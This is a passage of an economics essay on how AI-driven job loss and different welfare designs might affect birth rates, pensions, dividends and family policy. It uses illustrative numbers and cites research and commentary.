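Even that productivity gain might not appear. If AI had already made workers plentiful, firms would automate without a shortage of young people, so fewer births would add little to productivity. Fewer births would also do less damage, since fewer employers would be short of workers. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), a summary of the research, also warns that investment in the age of AI may not follow the old pattern.

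People who fear a shortage of workers and people who fear a shortage of jobs could both be right, but about different decades or different kinds of work. AI might leave many office workers without jobs while care homes still struggled to find staff. Baker (2026), in *It’s Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!*, argues that the two groups cannot both be right. Fortune (2024) quotes David Autor, one of Acemoglu's co-authors, predicting that rich countries would "run out of workers before we run out of jobs" unless immigration policy changed greatly.

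### Fewer people and fewer ideas

A smaller population could also slow technological progress. Many economists assume that progress depends on how many people there are to come up with ideas, and Smith cites Charles Jones (2022) as an example. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a machine, so one inventor can raise everybody's income.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that new ideas raise living standards by 1% this year and that this growth rate is proportional to the population. If the population stays the same, living standards keep growing by 1% a year indefinitely. If it shrinks by 1% a year, the growth rate falls by the same proportion, and living standards never rise above about 2.7 times today's level.

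The evidence from Acemoglu and colleagues does not settle this question. A country with few births can use ideas from abroad, so comparing countries reveals little about what would happen if the whole world had fewer inventors. AI matters more here, because systems that did research themselves would weaken the link between population and the number of ideas. In his Caixin article, Liang argues that innovation will still depend on large human populations. If he is right, fewer births would reduce innovation even in a highly automated economy.

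### Births in a model with AI

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) predicts that AI will slightly raise births. Its economic model treats AI as a type of capital, separate from buildings and ordinary machines. In the model, better AI makes the economy richer, and households use part of the extra income to have more children.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers, which is higher when firms can more easily replace one with the other. Wabenga Yango sets it at 2. Above about 3, better AI lowers wages instead of raising them, and births fall too. He considers such a high value implausible because estimates for ordinary capital reach only about 1.3. But those estimates are for machines that still needed people to run them, so they are weak evidence about AI that could do a whole job.

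Ownership matters too. The model's equations for households imply that

births = constant × (1 + dividends ÷ wage)

where dividends are the income a household receives from firms. This is the earlier budget model with no cost in goods, so a pay rise on its own does not increase births. Births rise only if dividends grow faster than wages. The model assumes that all working households own a share of the firms, and it has no unemployment. It is therefore a poor guide to what happens to someone who loses a job to AI and owns no shares, unless the government pays that person a dividend.

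### Pensions and dividends paid from capital

Whether fewer births strain public finances depends on what the government taxes. In many countries, today's workers pay for today's pensions:

pension = tax rate × average wage × workers ÷ retirees

Fewer births eventually reduce the number of workers, and AI could reduce average wages as well. If the money comes from a tax on capital instead, the number of workers drops out of the formula:

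pension = revenue from the capital tax ÷ retirees

The table uses invented numbers, with a 20% tax on wages or a fixed 3,000 from capital.

| Situation | Workers | Retirees | Average wage | Pension from wage tax | Pension from capital tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 300 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Fewer workers | 240 | 100 | 50 | 24 | 30 |
| Fewer workers, wages halved | 240 | 100 | 25 | 12 | 30 |
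| Smaller generation retires | 240 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 37.5 |

A capital tax would not fully protect pensions. If machines still needed people to run them, a shortage of workers would reduce profits and therefore tax revenue. Owners might also move their capital abroad. Retirees need care as well as money, which is a problem if machines remain worse at care than at housework.

A fund that pays every resident an equal dividend makes the arithmetic of births starker. Suppose a fund earns 40 billion a year and pays all of it out:

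dividend = fund income ÷ population

With 10 million people, each receives 4,000. If the fund's income stays the same, each receives 3,333 if the population grows to 12 million and 5,000 if it shrinks to 8 million.

A couple who have a baby gain 4,000 a year in this example, and almost all of it comes out of other people's dividends. Each person's dividend shrinks unless the fund's income grows as fast as the population. Under a wage-tax pension, by contrast, other people's children help to pay for your retirement. Voters who live on dividends could come to see births and immigration as a cost. That would change if the children eventually increased the fund's income, through work or ideas, by at least as much as they received.

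### Children people want but do not have

A common argument for raising births is that parents bear most of the cost of children while everyone benefits. Liang uses it to call for larger national allowances, on which China spends 0.07% of GDP, compared with 1–1.3% in countries with higher birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, also argues that markets will not correct the decline. But if a fund financed by capital supported most people, the tax benefit to others of an extra child would shrink or disappear. The argument would then rest mainly on the ideas, care and other contributions that machines could not replace.

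The argument that people have fewer children than they want does not depend on any of this. In her Washington Examiner article, Schweer compares an American ideal of 2.7 children with a total fertility rate of about 1.6. The comparison is misleading because the poll asked about the ideal family size in general, and the fertility rate is low partly because people are postponing births. Even so, some people clearly have fewer children than they wanted, and a welfare policy that made this more common would harm them regardless of its effect on GDP.

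This harm is also hard to reverse. A government can raise unemployment benefits next year if they are too low, and a displaced worker may retrain at 45, but a woman who waited too long for a steady job usually can't have the child later. The best evidence that this happens is Currie and Schwandt's finding that some American women never made up the births they missed in their early twenties, although the loss they found was small.

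### Objections to counting births

The most serious objection concerns reproductive freedom. Governments that want more births have sometimes forced women to have them. Goldin gives the example of Romania, where Nicolae Ceaușescu banned abortion in 1967. Births shot up, but she notes that such spikes rarely last. Offering families money is very different from banning abortion, as long as people have other ways to earn a living. If AI had removed most paid work, having a child might be one of the few ways to raise a household's income, and a large payment could pressure women into having children. Governments could reduce that risk by giving every adult enough to live on and keeping child payments close to what a child costs.

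A second objection is that cash, particularly unconditional cash, produces few extra births for the money. This is a good reason not to choose a basic income as a way to raise births. It matters less if a government has already decided to replace lost wages and is choosing how. Two designs with the same budget can affect births differently, so choosing the one with the better effect may cost nothing extra.

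Schweer gives a more optimistic example, the South Korean company Booyoung, which began paying employees 100 million won ($75,000) per child in 2024. Births among its employees then rose by 60%, but job applications also rose fivefold, so the company may have attracted people who already planned to have children. A national payment could attract such people only through immigration.

Some people argue that there are better reasons to help families than raising the birth rate, such as reducing child poverty or giving parents more time. Goldin points out that many policies can benefit parents and children without increasing births. It may also be hard for any payment to reverse the shift in priorities that Kearney and Levine describe. These are reasons not to judge a child allowance by the number of births it produces. But statistics on child poverty and parents' working hours cover only people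 who already have children, so they would leave out a 30-year-old who wants a child but has never found steady work.

The long delay before a newborn can work is another reason for doubt. Germany's large post-war generation is retiring now, and the Bundesbank's *The impact of demographic change on labour supply and growth in Germany* (2026) forecasts that the shrinking supply of labour will slow growth over the next ten years. More births in 2027 could not change that, and until the mid-2040s they would add people who need support. In *Sind die Probleme der Bevölkerungsalterung durch eine höhere Geburtenrate lösbar?*, Berkel, Börsch-Supan and colleagues (2002) simulated whether more births would solve the problems of ageing in Germany and got mixed results. Nobody knows how much human work an economy with AI will need in 2050, which weakens the usual argument that the delay is a reason to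 start early. The delay is irrelevant to the interests of people who want a child now.

### How different benefits could affect births

Few of these policies have been tried on the scale mass displacement would require, so the comparison below relies mostly on evidence from the other policies and shocks described earlier.

| Policy | Likely effect on births | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal payment per adult | Small rise | Does not grow when a child arrives |
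| Equal payment per person | Larger rise, partly from earlier births | Could pressure people who have little other income |
| Wage insurance | Prevents part of a fall among settled workers | Useless if there is no new job |
| Job guarantee | Could bring first births forward | The job may not lead to a career |
| Shorter hours | Uncertain | Lower pay could cancel the gain in time |
| Leave based on past earnings | Supports births among people with steady jobs | Excludes people who never found a first job |

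Paying everyone instead of only adults would shift money from childless households to families with children. Suppose a fifth of the population are children and the government can afford $12,000 a year for each adult. For the same money, it could pay every person $9,600. A childless couple would then receive $19,200 a year instead of $24,000, while a couple with two children would receive $38,400 instead of $24,000. Each child would bring in about $173,000 by the age of 18. That is far more than Spain's or Quebec's payments, so their results can't be scaled up to predict how many extra births paying everyone would cause.

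Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the difference between the old wage and a lower new one, usually for a limited time. If someone moved from a $50,000 job to a $30,000 one, a scheme that covered half the gap would add $10,000 a year. It would suit workers like those in the plant-closure studies, most of whom soon found another job. But it pays only people who work, so someone who took time off to have a baby would lose the insurance payment as well as the wage. It also wouldn't help people who have never had a job, because they have no old wage to insure.

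A job guarantee, under which the government offers work to anyone who wants it, does most for couples who see a job as a condition for parenthood. It could also do more than cash to protect men's chances of finding a partner, and it would give young people an earnings record. But the evidence that couples in steady work are more likely to have a first child comes from ordinary jobs. People might not feel settled in a guaranteed job if they saw it as a stopgap or expected the next government to abolish the scheme.

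Shorter hours could spread the remaining work across more people. If AI cut the work available to 100 full-time employees by a fifth, an employer could dismiss 20 of them or move everyone from 40 hours a week to 32. Shortening the week would keep more young people in work and give parents more time. Adserà suggests that policymakers could pair shorter hours with taxes on AI. A separate problem is who would pay for the lost hours, since couples could afford less if their pay also fell by a fifth.

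It is also unclear how much extra time or flexibility raises births. Davis and colleagues found that remote work increased births, but Pedro's blog post *Can working from home lead to more children?* (2026) reports the opposite result from a working paper by Andrew Johnston. Parents might also spend free time and money on giving each child an advantage. idw's *More Pressure, Fewer Children* (2025) describes research suggesting that competition between parents over education and activities lowers births. A family that pays for extra tutoring raises the standard for its neighbours, so everyone could end up spending more without any child getting ahead.

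Parental leave based on earnings would work worst if AI mainly reduced entry-level hiring. Under a scheme that replaces 80% of pay, a woman who earned $40,000 gets $32,000 for a year at home, while a woman of the same age who never found a job gets nothing unless there is a minimum payment. Like displaced women in Norway, she may want to delay having a child until she qualifies. That makes sense if she will find a job in a few months, but not if the search takes ten years. A flat minimum for every new parent, with earnings-related pay on top, would remove much of the reason to wait.

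### Ignoring births, monitoring them or trying to raise them

People who would leave births out of welfare policy can argue that low birth rates do little harm, or that the world has plenty of people. Seager makes the first argument. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis come close to it. They think lasting low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The most developed countries have declining birth rates, endangering their economies*. Crooked Timber's *Are pro-natalists living on the same planet?* (2025) makes the second argument, pointing out that plausible projections show world population growing for decades and ending the century above its present level. That growth does little for a couple in Italy who can't afford a child. None of these sources discusses whether a benefit for displaced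 workers should take account of its effect on births.

At the other extreme, Liang and Schweer want governments to raise births and see AI as a reason to act sooner. Liang proposes allowances, public childcare and shorter working weeks, while Schweer wants a cash bonus for new mothers. Hess shares their aim. Fortune quotes Elon Musk calling falling birth rates "the biggest danger civilization faces by far". This position is hardest to defend if AI replaces most human work, since much of the economic case for more births assumes the children will have jobs.

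Monitoring births is a middle option between these positions. Adserà comes closest to it, treating AI's effect on inequalities in family formation as an open question for research and policy. It also fits Goldin's view, since she told Bloomberg that she studies fertility because she worries about what stops people from having children they want, not necessarily because population decline would be a disaster (Foxman, 2026, *Nobel laureate Goldin says male 'duds' are weighing on birth rates*).

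The evidence best supports monitoring how AI-driven job loss affects births. The likely effects are too small and uncertain to make births a good policy target, but lost births may never be made up, so it is worth detecting any effect early. A benefit trial would need about 20,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 15% to 16% in the share who have a child. In the Nordic countries, birth registers linked to tax and employment records already cover whole populations, so researchers could follow both workers who lost a job and young people who never found a first one.

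Regular surveys would have to ask the same groups how many children they want. If births fell among people who had lost work to AI, but they still wanted as many children as before, the government could look for the obstacle, such as a parental leave rule that requires past earnings. If fewer of them wanted children, the fall in births alone would not be a reason to change their benefits.
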